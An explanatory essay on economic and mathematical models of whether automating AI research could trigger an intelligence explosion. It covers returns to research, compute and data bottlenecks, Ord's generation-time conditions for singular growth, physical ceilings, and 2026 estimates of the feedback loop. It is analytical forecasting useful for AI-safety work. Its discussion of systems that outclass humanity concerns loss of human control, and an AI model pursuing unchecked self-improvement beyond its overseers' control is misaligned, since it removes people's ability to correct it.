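Nobody can measure λ and β separately with much confidence, because "technology" has no natural unit. It is easier to estimate their ratio, λ/β, which is the return to research, or the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the research effort behind it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate this ratio from history in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They also call this ratio *r*, but it differs from the exponent in the table, although both have a threshold of 1. With no duplicated effort, an exponent of 1.2 corresponds to a return of 1.25, and an exponent of 0.8 to a return of 0.83.

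They explain the threshold with a toy model in which research consists of papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, which doubles the number of researchers, so the first doubling takes two months. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is fizzling out. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in six weeks, and if that pattern continues, the doublings keep getting shorter. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

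Human researchers have been improving software for decades, so Eth and Davidson could compare how fast it improved with how fast the human effort grew. They gave most weight to computer vision, for which the research group Epoch AI had estimated a return of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data a game-playing system needs, and 3.5 for solving logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. Across algorithms of every kind, efficiency rose by about 28% a year while the number of people working on them grew by perhaps 7%. That suggests a return of 4, though Eth and Davidson put little trust in this figure.

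The computer-vision estimate covers only training efficiency, so it leaves out gains from fine-tuning, from tools built around a model and from making a model run faster. None of the estimates fully captures abilities that earlier systems lacked. Eth and Davidson thought that allowing for these omissions might double the return and then double it again, and their best guess was 1 to 4. But all the data came from years when computing power was growing quickly, and they wanted to know what would happen if it stopped growing, so they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2.

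A range of 0.5 to 2 includes both a clear fizzle and a clear explosion. The adjustments are also larger than the gap between most of the raw estimates and 1, so the answer depends more on the authors' judgement about the adjustments than on the measurements. The exercise does establish that the return could plausibly be above 1, which Good and Chalmers had not established. If software at first gets twice as good every month, even a return of 0.7 makes it about thirty times better within the first year. With a return of 3, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth takes 5.

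In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely on newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central figures for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. If the return stayed at that level after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace in about a year and a half.

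### A chain of three responses

These calculations begin at the moment when AI does all of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that also applies earlier, while people and AI systems share the work. It multiplies three responses, each of them the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%:

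- algorithmic efficiency to research effort, once the growing difficulty of ideas has had its effect
- research effort to AI capability
- AI capability to algorithmic efficiency

The acceleration sustains itself if the proportional effects of each step on the next multiply to more than 1. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI systems 1.5% more capable, this raises the laboratory's effective research effort by 0.75%, and the extra effort eventually yields another 0.75% gain in efficiency. The product is 1.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, so each round of the loop adds a smaller gain than the last. If better AI raised research effort twice as much, and nothing else in the laboratory changed, the product would be 1.5 and the loop would accelerate.

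No single response has to exceed 1, but if one is close to zero, the others can't make up for it. The scale used to measure capability doesn't matter, because it affects the second and third responses in opposite directions and cancels out. The first response is Jones's λ/β again. In the model where copies multiply, doubling efficiency doubles the staff, so the other two responses together equal 1. Cunningham's condition then becomes Eth and Davidson's.

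The hardest factor to measure is how much research effort grows as AI becomes more capable. An engineer may write code four times as fast with a better model, but the laboratory gains less than that if its experiments take as long as before. Companies publish very little that would help outsiders estimate the difference. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the product below 1 for now.

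A product above 1 can later fall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Once AI makes that process a hundred times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Efficiency nearly doubles, but little further gain is possible until someone improves the other process. Some techniques also have a natural limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly exhausts the improvements it is good at. These are most likely where checking a result takes few resources, as with making an existing model run faster, and less likely in the design of new architectures, where checking takes many.

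### Capabilities that feed the loop

Capability has so far been treated as a single quantity, so Kelly's complaint about a single scale of intelligence applies to it. Cunningham and colleagues partly answer this complaint by dividing capabilities into narrow and broad. Narrow capabilities help to find better algorithms. Broad capabilities, such as running a company or caring for patients, raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities appear in the condition for acceleration in algorithmic efficiency, because only they feed back into AI research.

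AI research could therefore outrun the rest of the economy even without the regulatory delays that Yudkowsky pointed to. Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each further gain in efficiency improves them. Suppose the total feedback on efficiency is 1.2, above the threshold of 1, but every 1% gain in efficiency weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.3%. The feedback for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below the threshold, so progress in the laboratory explodes while growth in hospitals and law firms slows down.

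Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is the more likely of the two in the near term. They expect it to extend beyond AI research to other work that computers can check, including much of mathematics and programming, while messier fields lag behind. They say the gap might close if a system that only pursues better benchmark scores discovers how to learn from very few examples, since a model that learns this way could pick up a new job while doing it.

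A very fast loop that improved only the narrow capabilities would produce a system that is superhuman at writing training code but unremarkable at persuading a parliament, which falls short of an artificial god. But separating narrow capabilities from the rest is a simplification, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and nobody has yet measured how much progress on one side carries over to the other.

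### Linked loops

Better AI software can help to design better chips, which can then run more AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress and automation in one make research in the others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if none of them could do so alone.

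A small example shows how this can happen. Let software *S* and hardware *H* grow according to

Ṡ = S^0.7 · H^0.4 and Ḣ = H^0.7 · S^0.4

If hardware doesn't improve, the exponent on software is 0.7, and software research fizzles. If hardware and software start at the same level and improve together, *H* always equals *S*, so the exponents add up to 1.1 and both accelerate, even though each would fizzle alone.

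In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of other sectors leads to singular growth within six years. This result matters most if the software loop falls slightly short on its own. It is weaker evidence about speed, because the hardware loop has to wait for new chip factories. A faster version of the economic loop already exists inside AI companies, where a better model brings in revenue or investment that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues note that this can improve capabilities without any visible effect on national output. They also note the risk that the economy may not grow fast enough to keep paying for ever larger investments.

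### Computing power for experiments

The most serious objection to an explosion driven by software alone is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. If more thinking can't make up for a shortage of experiments, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting to use computers, like a hundred bakers sharing one oven.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that if extra labour can easily replace computing power, the condition for an explosion is the familiar one, λ greater than β. If it can't, research effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off the explosion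 without any help.

In the intermediate case, labour and computing power each account for a fixed share of research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the share of computing power at about two-thirds. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort by only about 26%, and the effective return falls to roughly a third of what it would otherwise be. Even the highest estimate that Chan and colleagues cite, 1.9, would fall to about 0.6, well below 1.

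Whitfill and Wu tested whether computing power can easily replace researchers, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over those years compared with researchers' wages. If it can easily replace researchers, the companies should have used much more of it per researcher as its relative price fell. They used about 2.6% more for each 1% fall, which implies that the two are good substitutes.

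But frontier models were growing too, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the best current model. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they found that the price of an experiment had risen faster than wages, and their estimate of substitutability fell to about zero. Under that estimate, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

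The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio they took from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. According to a later Epoch estimate that Cunningham and colleagues quote, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The result wouldn't change if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but a change in the true ratio over the decade could invalidate it, especially in the version with near-frontier experiments.

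Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers learn to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop can run experiments of that size. This helps only if experiments of that size are still informative. Whitfill and Wu point out that more efficient algorithms increase the size of the frontier model and the effective compute available for experiments in equal proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

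The better reply is that researchers may not need near-frontier experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and choose more carefully what to test. If they became steadily better at extrapolating from small experiments, the limit that computing power sets on their progress would keep rising. An AI company could test quite cheaply whether this would happen, for instance by giving research teams computing budgets of randomly chosen sizes. No company has published such a trial.

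### Algorithms that need scale

Even if experiments turn out not to be a problem, the algorithms that researchers discover might work well only in very large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained models at a range of sizes to compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older network called an LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding level. Other improvements, such as a better method of adjusting the network during training, gave about the same proportional benefit at every size.

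Part of what looks like progress in algorithms is progress in using more computing power, and it might have been much smaller if computing power had not grown. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability equals efficiency times training computation, *A* × *T*, so better algorithms can always make up for a lack of chips. Suppose instead that capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further, to 1,000 or a million, does nothing until somebody builds more data centres.

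They reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were searching at large scale. While computing power grew several-fold each year, nobody had much reason to look for methods that do more with a fixed amount, or the means to recognise a method that needed more powerful hardware than existed at the time. A large number of AIs doing research on a fixed stock of chips would search for different things, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent.

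This may well be true, but it assumes returns that no one has measured. The historical estimates come from a search that people carried out with growing computing power, and there is no comparable record for a search at a fixed scale. The finding is therefore a good reason to treat the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 as optimistic for a loop that runs on software alone, but it is a much weaker objection to an explosion in which the supply of chips keeps growing.

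### Data

A lack of better data may also delay better algorithms. Beren Millidge, whose argument Cunningham and colleagues cite, holds that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. A company can make some of these gains, such as filtering junk out of web text, only once. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, and people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system that outperforms them.

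AI companies have found a way round the shortage of data in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that pass a test. This method suits AI research unusually well because a change to the training code either speeds up training or doesn't, and the test can run in the same data centre, whereas a test in biology may involve growing cells for a month. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to hold back broad capabilities than the narrow ones that drive the loop, and could itself produce the lopsided acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

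### Human judgement

Some research tasks may resist automation for a long time. The usual example is taste, the ability to choose which problems are worth working on. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the standard model ignores taste. If only the total quantity of labour mattered, as that model assumes, some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Hardly anyone believes that, and many mediocre AI systems working together may do no better than the students.

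In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, all of which have to get done, and AI can perform only some of them. AI progress has to both extend the share of tasks that AI can perform and supply more AI labour for those tasks. The tasks left to people limit total research, but the limit rises quickly as their share shrinks. Under a moderate assumption about how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, the model implies that unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks raises total research to at most about six times what people achieve alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is more than 300 times.

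An explosion therefore doesn't require full automation, provided that automation keeps spreading fast enough. Davidson and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their network of sectors. Tadepalli estimates both speeds, measuring the spread of automation by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Each doubling of research effort appears to double the ceiling about 3.45 times and the supply of AI labour about 1.07 times. Both figures must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. They are very uncertain, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. The model leaves out computing power for experiments and training, so that percentage applies only if neither of the two preceding bottlenecks limits progress.

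Cunningham and colleagues also cite two pieces of direct evidence about judgement. In an assessment by Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at choosing what to do next in a research project 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. In an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, much sooner than they do for human contributors. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence, but they are consistent with current systems being good at finding easy improvements and weaker at seeing where to look for new ones.

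### Too many researchers at once

Even AIs that are perfect substitutes for human researchers might get in one another's way. Jones's λ already allows for duplicated effort, but it implies that each doubling of the workforce brings the same proportional gain, whether from ten to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to try one change and see the result before anybody can sensibly choose the next.

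Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. This limit rises as people or machines invent better ways to divide up work and combine the results. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but a slower one. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, handing research over to AI makes progress permanently faster but doesn't make it accelerate.

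AI researchers have some advantages over human ones. New copies need no training, they can share code and notes instantly, and they don't leave to found a competitor. Trammell expects that far more researchers will be able to work together once they are machines. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and the same blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The historical estimates don't show how much this matters, because no human research field has grown from thousands of people to millions within a few years. Trammell proposes giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents, for the same length of time, to find the size at which extra agents stop helping.

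## How steep can the growth get, and where does it stop?

AI progress can keep speeding up, and even overtake every exponential curve, while remaining finite on every date. In the equation Ȧ = k·A^r, any exponent above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date, but the philosopher Toby Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula. Such finite growth becomes the normal result once we allow for the time that each round of improvement takes.

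### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord's counterexample is

Ȧ = A · log(A)

The growth rate here is log(*A*), which rises without limit as *A* rises, so the growth is faster than exponential. But a logarithm rises slowly enough that the curve never becomes vertical. Suppose that *A* starts at 2 and reaches 4 after a year. The next doubling takes 7 months, the one after that takes 5, and the tenth takes less than two months. Ten doublings take about three and a half years, a thousand take about ten years, and a million take about twenty.

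To find out whether growth is singular, we can add up the time spent at each height. If *A* rises at a speed of *f*(*A*), the time needed to climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, the growth is singular. The total is finite for *A*² and infinite for *A* log(*A*). A small change in the formula can make the difference, since squaring the logarithm in *A* log(*A*) is enough to make the total finite.

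The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier found the same boundary between exponential growth and a singularity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), he imagined computers producing the knowledge that makes computers better. If total computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, it grows only exponentially. If each computer's speed and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises as the square of knowledge, which is enough to produce a singularity. He had expected such a mild assumption to give tame growth. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), he added a logarithm and got growth that was "vastly fast" but never reached infinity in finite time.

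Ord suggests how the logarithm might arise in practice. If *A* is the number of AI researchers, each might become slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn a little from one another. He admits that this is a narrow case, and that duplicated effort or harder problems could easily make the growth slower.

### Generation time

In all these equations, improvements take effect immediately. In practice, AI improves in steps, because somebody has to design a change, test it and often train a new model before the next round can use it. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short for most listeners to notice, but a step in AI research can last for months.

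The time that one round takes is the generation time. Call the length of the *n*th round *T*ₙ and the gain in capability from it Δ*A*ₙ. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

If the rounds take infinite time in total, only finitely many can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If both the total time and the total gain are finite, capability never rises by more than that total gain. If the total time is finite but the total gain is infinite, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and together they raise capability past every level.

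Doing better on one condition can't make up for falling short on the other. In one of Ord's examples, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* months and multiplies *A* by 2^A. Starting from 1, *A* goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after just over two months it has 620 digits. But it never becomes infinite, because the rounds take 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … months, which has no finite total. In his other example, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 months and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. After 100 months *A* has risen by only about 500, yet it reaches infinity before month 101. So knowing whether growth is singular gives us very little idea of how fast it would be at any stage people could observe.

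Doubling times, which researchers quote more often, don't settle the question either. Suppose each round takes a year and squares capability, so that *A* goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5, and heads towards zero, but there is no singularity because the generation time is still a year.

### A floor under each round

The familiar example of chip designers who run on their own chips simplifies a model from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). In the original, the cost of computing halves every four years at first, then faster as machines join the community of computer scientists. The date of the singularity, when the model reaches infinity, depends on spending. If a year's budget buys, at the starting price, as much research capacity as all the human computer scientists provide, the singularity comes after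 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

In the simplified version, successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. Suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because making and testing new chips takes at least that long.

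| Time | Computing speed with no floor | Computing speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Year 3½ | 8 | 8 |
| Year 3¾ | 16 | 16 |
| Year 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| Year 5 | – | 512 |
| Year 6 | – | 8,192 |

With the floor, growth settles into a steady exponential of four doublings a year, or a factor of 16. Growth that fast is still worrying, even though it is no longer an explosion in the strict sense. A floor of one month would allow growth of about 4,000-fold a year. A floor almost certainly exists, so the more important question is how low it is.

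*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives rough figures for current delays. Training a leading model took about three months, making enough new chips to match the existing stock would take many months, and building a chip factory takes years. But an AI agent can rewrite the software around its own model, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. Ord expects repeated rewrites of this kind to stop yielding improvements quickly unless the model itself also gets better.

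Training runs could get shorter too. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that a company can use a twofold gain in training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. If software would have to double five times for research to run twice as fast without retraining, it has to double six times with retraining, because the extra doubling is used to halve the training time. The need to retrain therefore slows the acceleration but doesn't stop it. In a simple simulation that starts with a 100-day training run, capability goes to infinity after about 16 months, compared with about 5 months without retraining.

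The simulation reaches infinity only because it sets no lower limit on retraining time. Ord is probably right that training times would stop falling at some point, but Forethought's argument still shows that the present three months isn't a natural limit. Davidson and colleagues suggest a theoretical top speed at which effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra chips, might double about once a day and so grow a thousandfold in ten days. They doubt that progress would necessarily get that fast, but their figure shows how much faster than today it could become without reaching a singularity.

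### From human pace to plateau

With a floor on generation time and a ceiling on capability, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through four phases:

- **Human-paced exponential.** People do the research, and capability doubles at a steady rate.
- **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the work, so each round gets shorter and growth is faster than exponential.
- **Machine-paced exponential.** Rounds can't get any shorter, and growth is steady again but much faster than before.
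- **Plateau.** Capability approaches a ceiling and growth slows down.

Suppose each round of improvement doubles capability, and the rounds take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks before reaching a floor of one month. Capability rises 16-fold during the acceleration, which lasts just under two years. If there is room for a trillionfold improvement altogether, the remaining rise of about 60 billion times takes roughly another three years at one month per round. Most of the increase in capability therefore comes after the growth rate has stopped rising, so the end of the acceleration would not mean that the explosion was nearly over.

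The usual formula for the last phase is Ȧ = k·A·(1 − A/K), where *K* is the ceiling. When *A* is 1% of *K*, growth is 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling, and at half of *K* it is 50% slower. The slowdown is therefore hard to notice until capability is already close to the ceiling. The four phases depend on each round multiplying capability by about the same amount. If each round added a fixed amount instead, capability would grow linearly at the floor.

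### Six ceilings

Ord lists six places where an intelligence explosion might stop. They differ a good deal in the kind of system they would leave behind, though he doesn't sort them that way.

| Ceiling | What stops further progress | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The starting system | Flaws in the first self-improving AI that it can't repair | At most an artificial genius |
| Training data | Too little data from which to learn some skills | An artificial genius with uneven abilities |
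| The type of algorithm | Even the best neural network may be far from the best possible design | Either |
| The type of hardware | Even the best silicon chip may be far from the physical limits | Possibly an artificial god |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has only one star | Probably an artificial god |
| Intelligence itself | Even perfect reasoning can't replace every experiment or predict every chaotic system | An artificial god, though not an all-knowing one |

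Physical limits are probably too distant to hold AI at the level of a genius. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could multiply effective computing power by about a trillion. It starts from a future model that takes about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in a lifetime of learning, so matching human efficiency would provide a 100,000-fold gain. Forethought allows for a further factor of between 10,000 and 10 billion beyond human efficiency, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to fit brains inside skulls.

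Chips could improve about 200-fold with present technology, and perhaps a millionfold before reaching a basic limit on how little energy ordinary computing can use. Using far more of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would allow about 100,000 times as much chip production. These are very rough estimates from what Forethought calls a rough research note.

Intelligence does not grow in proportion to effective computing power. According to Davidson and colleagues, each advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has recently taken about a thousandfold increase in effective computing power. If this continued, a trillionfold increase would bring four more such advances, and better chips would add about two. Nobody knows whether six such advances would produce an artificial god, because nobody has a scale for measuring how far GPT-4 is from a system that outclasses humanity. Even with such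 a scale, we would still need to work out what the extra intelligence could achieve in the world.

For AI to stop at genius and never become a god, it would therefore have to hit one of the lower ceilings, most plausibly training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a "human-quality ceiling", above which AI can't simply learn from the best human work and has to make better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each problem for much longer. New techniques also lack training data. An AI may understand today's designs well because people have written millions of pages about them, but it has no such pages about a design it has just invented.

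Forethought argues that these problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. If three successive improvements would have taken 10, 8 and 6.4 months, and poor data makes each take 50% longer, they take 15, 12 and 9.6 months, so each is still faster than the last. This holds only if the slowdown is about the same each time. If good examples became steadily harder to produce, the slowdown would grow, which could cancel the acceleration and leave AI not far above its teachers. Because answers are easier to check in some fields than in others, this limit may differ between mathematics and running a government.

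A plateau needn't be permanent either. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly, then progress slows, and growth picks up again later as AI improves chips and the factories that make them. People might live alongside artificial geniuses for many years and mistakenly conclude that AI had reached its natural limit, when it was limited only by the available chips.

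### When infinity is only 100%

Some measures of capability can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of the average time between failures, a common measure in engineering. If an AI gets 90% of its tasks right and that figure rises by one percentage point a month, after ten months it will get every task right, and its average time between failures will be infinite.

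| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The middle column changes linearly, while the last column follows the curve given by Ȧ = k·A², with a singularity at month 10. Both describe the same system. The singularity means only that the system stops making mistakes on these tasks, and it might still be unable to do harder ones.

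Even whether growth is exponential depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for players, but every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity reaches infinity, its logarithm does so on the same date. But Ord's argument about failures shows that the singularity can still disappear when one scale has a maximum and the other doesn't.

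The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes people. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that this isn't how long an AI can work alone, and that AI systems usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

If an AI has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, its success rate falls to half after about 69 hours, which is its horizon. If the risk falls to 0.1%, the horizon is about 693 hours. If the risk falls to zero, because the AI catches and repairs every mistake, the horizon is infinite. A system would also have an infinite horizon if it had a better than even chance of success at every task people do, however long. That describes an artificial genius at least as well as a god. Ord thinks such a system might even be less intelligent than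 a person, if it lacked creativity or needed far more examples to learn something new.

How steep the growth looks also depends on which tasks are measured. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's tests of November 2026, AI systems kept improving exponentially at some work but were weaker at work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A time horizon measured only on tasks with checkable answers could go to infinity while judgement lagged behind.

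In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) compared the length of 228 tasks with how difficult 26 AI systems found them. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. How the AI is compared with humans can matter even more. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on LessWrong, defines the horizon as the task length at which people start to do better than the AI, which gives a figure of more than 800,000 years. If well-motivated experts would do about twice as well on the longest tasks as the people METR tested, the horizon drops to 36 minutes.

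### What a finite record can show

Nobody could confirm singular growth by watching it, because the condition for a singularity concerns every future round. In the example with the three-month floor, computing speed is the same in both histories for three years and nine months. Within the next three months, it reaches infinity in one history and doubles in the other. A slow start also doesn't rule out a singularity later.

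A real singularity might also be undetectable. If capability A follows Ȧ = A^1.001 and initially grows at 100% a year, a trillionfold rise in capability increases the growth rate by less than 3%, too little for anyone to tell the curve from an ordinary exponential. Yet by Moravec's formula, it reaches infinity after 1,000 years. Growth under Ȧ = A·log(A) never reaches infinity, but its acceleration is obvious almost from the start.

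Extrapolating such curves has failed before. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes several attempts to fit human population to *N* = *C*/(*T* − *t*), which becomes infinite at time *T*. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues put that date at 13 November 2026. The curve fitted the past well, but population growth fell behind it from about 1970, and the date has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. Sandberg still defends models of this kind because they can be accurate until something they leave out takes over, which in this case was people choosing to have fewer children.

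Ord's model also simplifies by using a single number for capability, which hides the difference between weak and strong recursive self-improvement that Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) also stress in *What Improves, Who Drives It*. It also assumes separate rounds, whereas a real company trains one model while it adjusts another and plans a third. This overlap makes the generation time harder to measure, but a discovery would still take a definite time to speed up the search for the next one.

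The theorem also can't be used to estimate how likely an explosion is. According to a summary of Ord's July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause one. But he doesn't consider slower growth safe, because AI research running ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into a year without changing the shape of the growth curve.

Ord recommends watching how the returns to research change over time, and how quickly and how far the generation time falls. Companies already know how long their training runs take, and he suggests that governments might require them to report it, both for a model's initial training and for the later stage in which it practises on problems with checkable answers. If training runs shortened from three months to three weeks, each round of improvement could follow the last about four times as fast, though this would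 not prove that a singularity was coming.

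## How strong is the feedback loop in 2026?

In September 2026, the feedback loop was probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively concluded this by estimating the three responses whose product must exceed 1 in their condition. They estimate that each improvement in AI would have to help research nearly twice as much as it does now to meet that condition. The estimate is so rough that one plausible change to the inputs reverses the conclusion. Most of what companies have published since suggests that the loop is getting stronger.

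### The 15% threshold

The calculation measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. One point is a small step. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than the previous version, Claude Opus 4.7.

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the response of efficiency to effort at 1. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the ECI. The remaining response, *x*, is the proportional rise in research effort that one more ECI point brings. They had almost no evidence about *x*, so they worked out how large it would have to be:

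1 × 6.5 × *x* > 1, so *x* > 0.15

If switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive, the acceleration would sustain itself.

To see how close companies might be, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points less. They assumed that the older model gave engineers no speed-up at all. Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gives

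ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9% a point. The product of the three responses is then about 0.56.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If the responses stayed constant, a product of 0.56 would eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop, given the same growth in researchers and chips for experiments. Progress would keep that pace only as long as companies kept adding people and chips.

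### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The fourfold figure comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The figure also covers only the tasks that people do, but research needs computing power for experiments too. Both the fourfold figure and the assumption of no speed-up in early 2025 are guesses about productivity, which nobody measured directly.

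Other inputs may be wrong in the opposite direction. The threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth for all methods combined. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

| Assumption | Gain per ECI point | Gain needed |
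|---|---|---|
| As published | 9% | 15% |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 4% | 15% |
| People's work is a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 7% |
| Staff were only 1.2 times as productive after the first 10 points | 20% for the last 6 points | 15% |

The last row matters most for judging the present. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and AI probably helped much less at the start than at the end. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the response is probably rising. A company could therefore have passed the threshold recently even though the average is below it.

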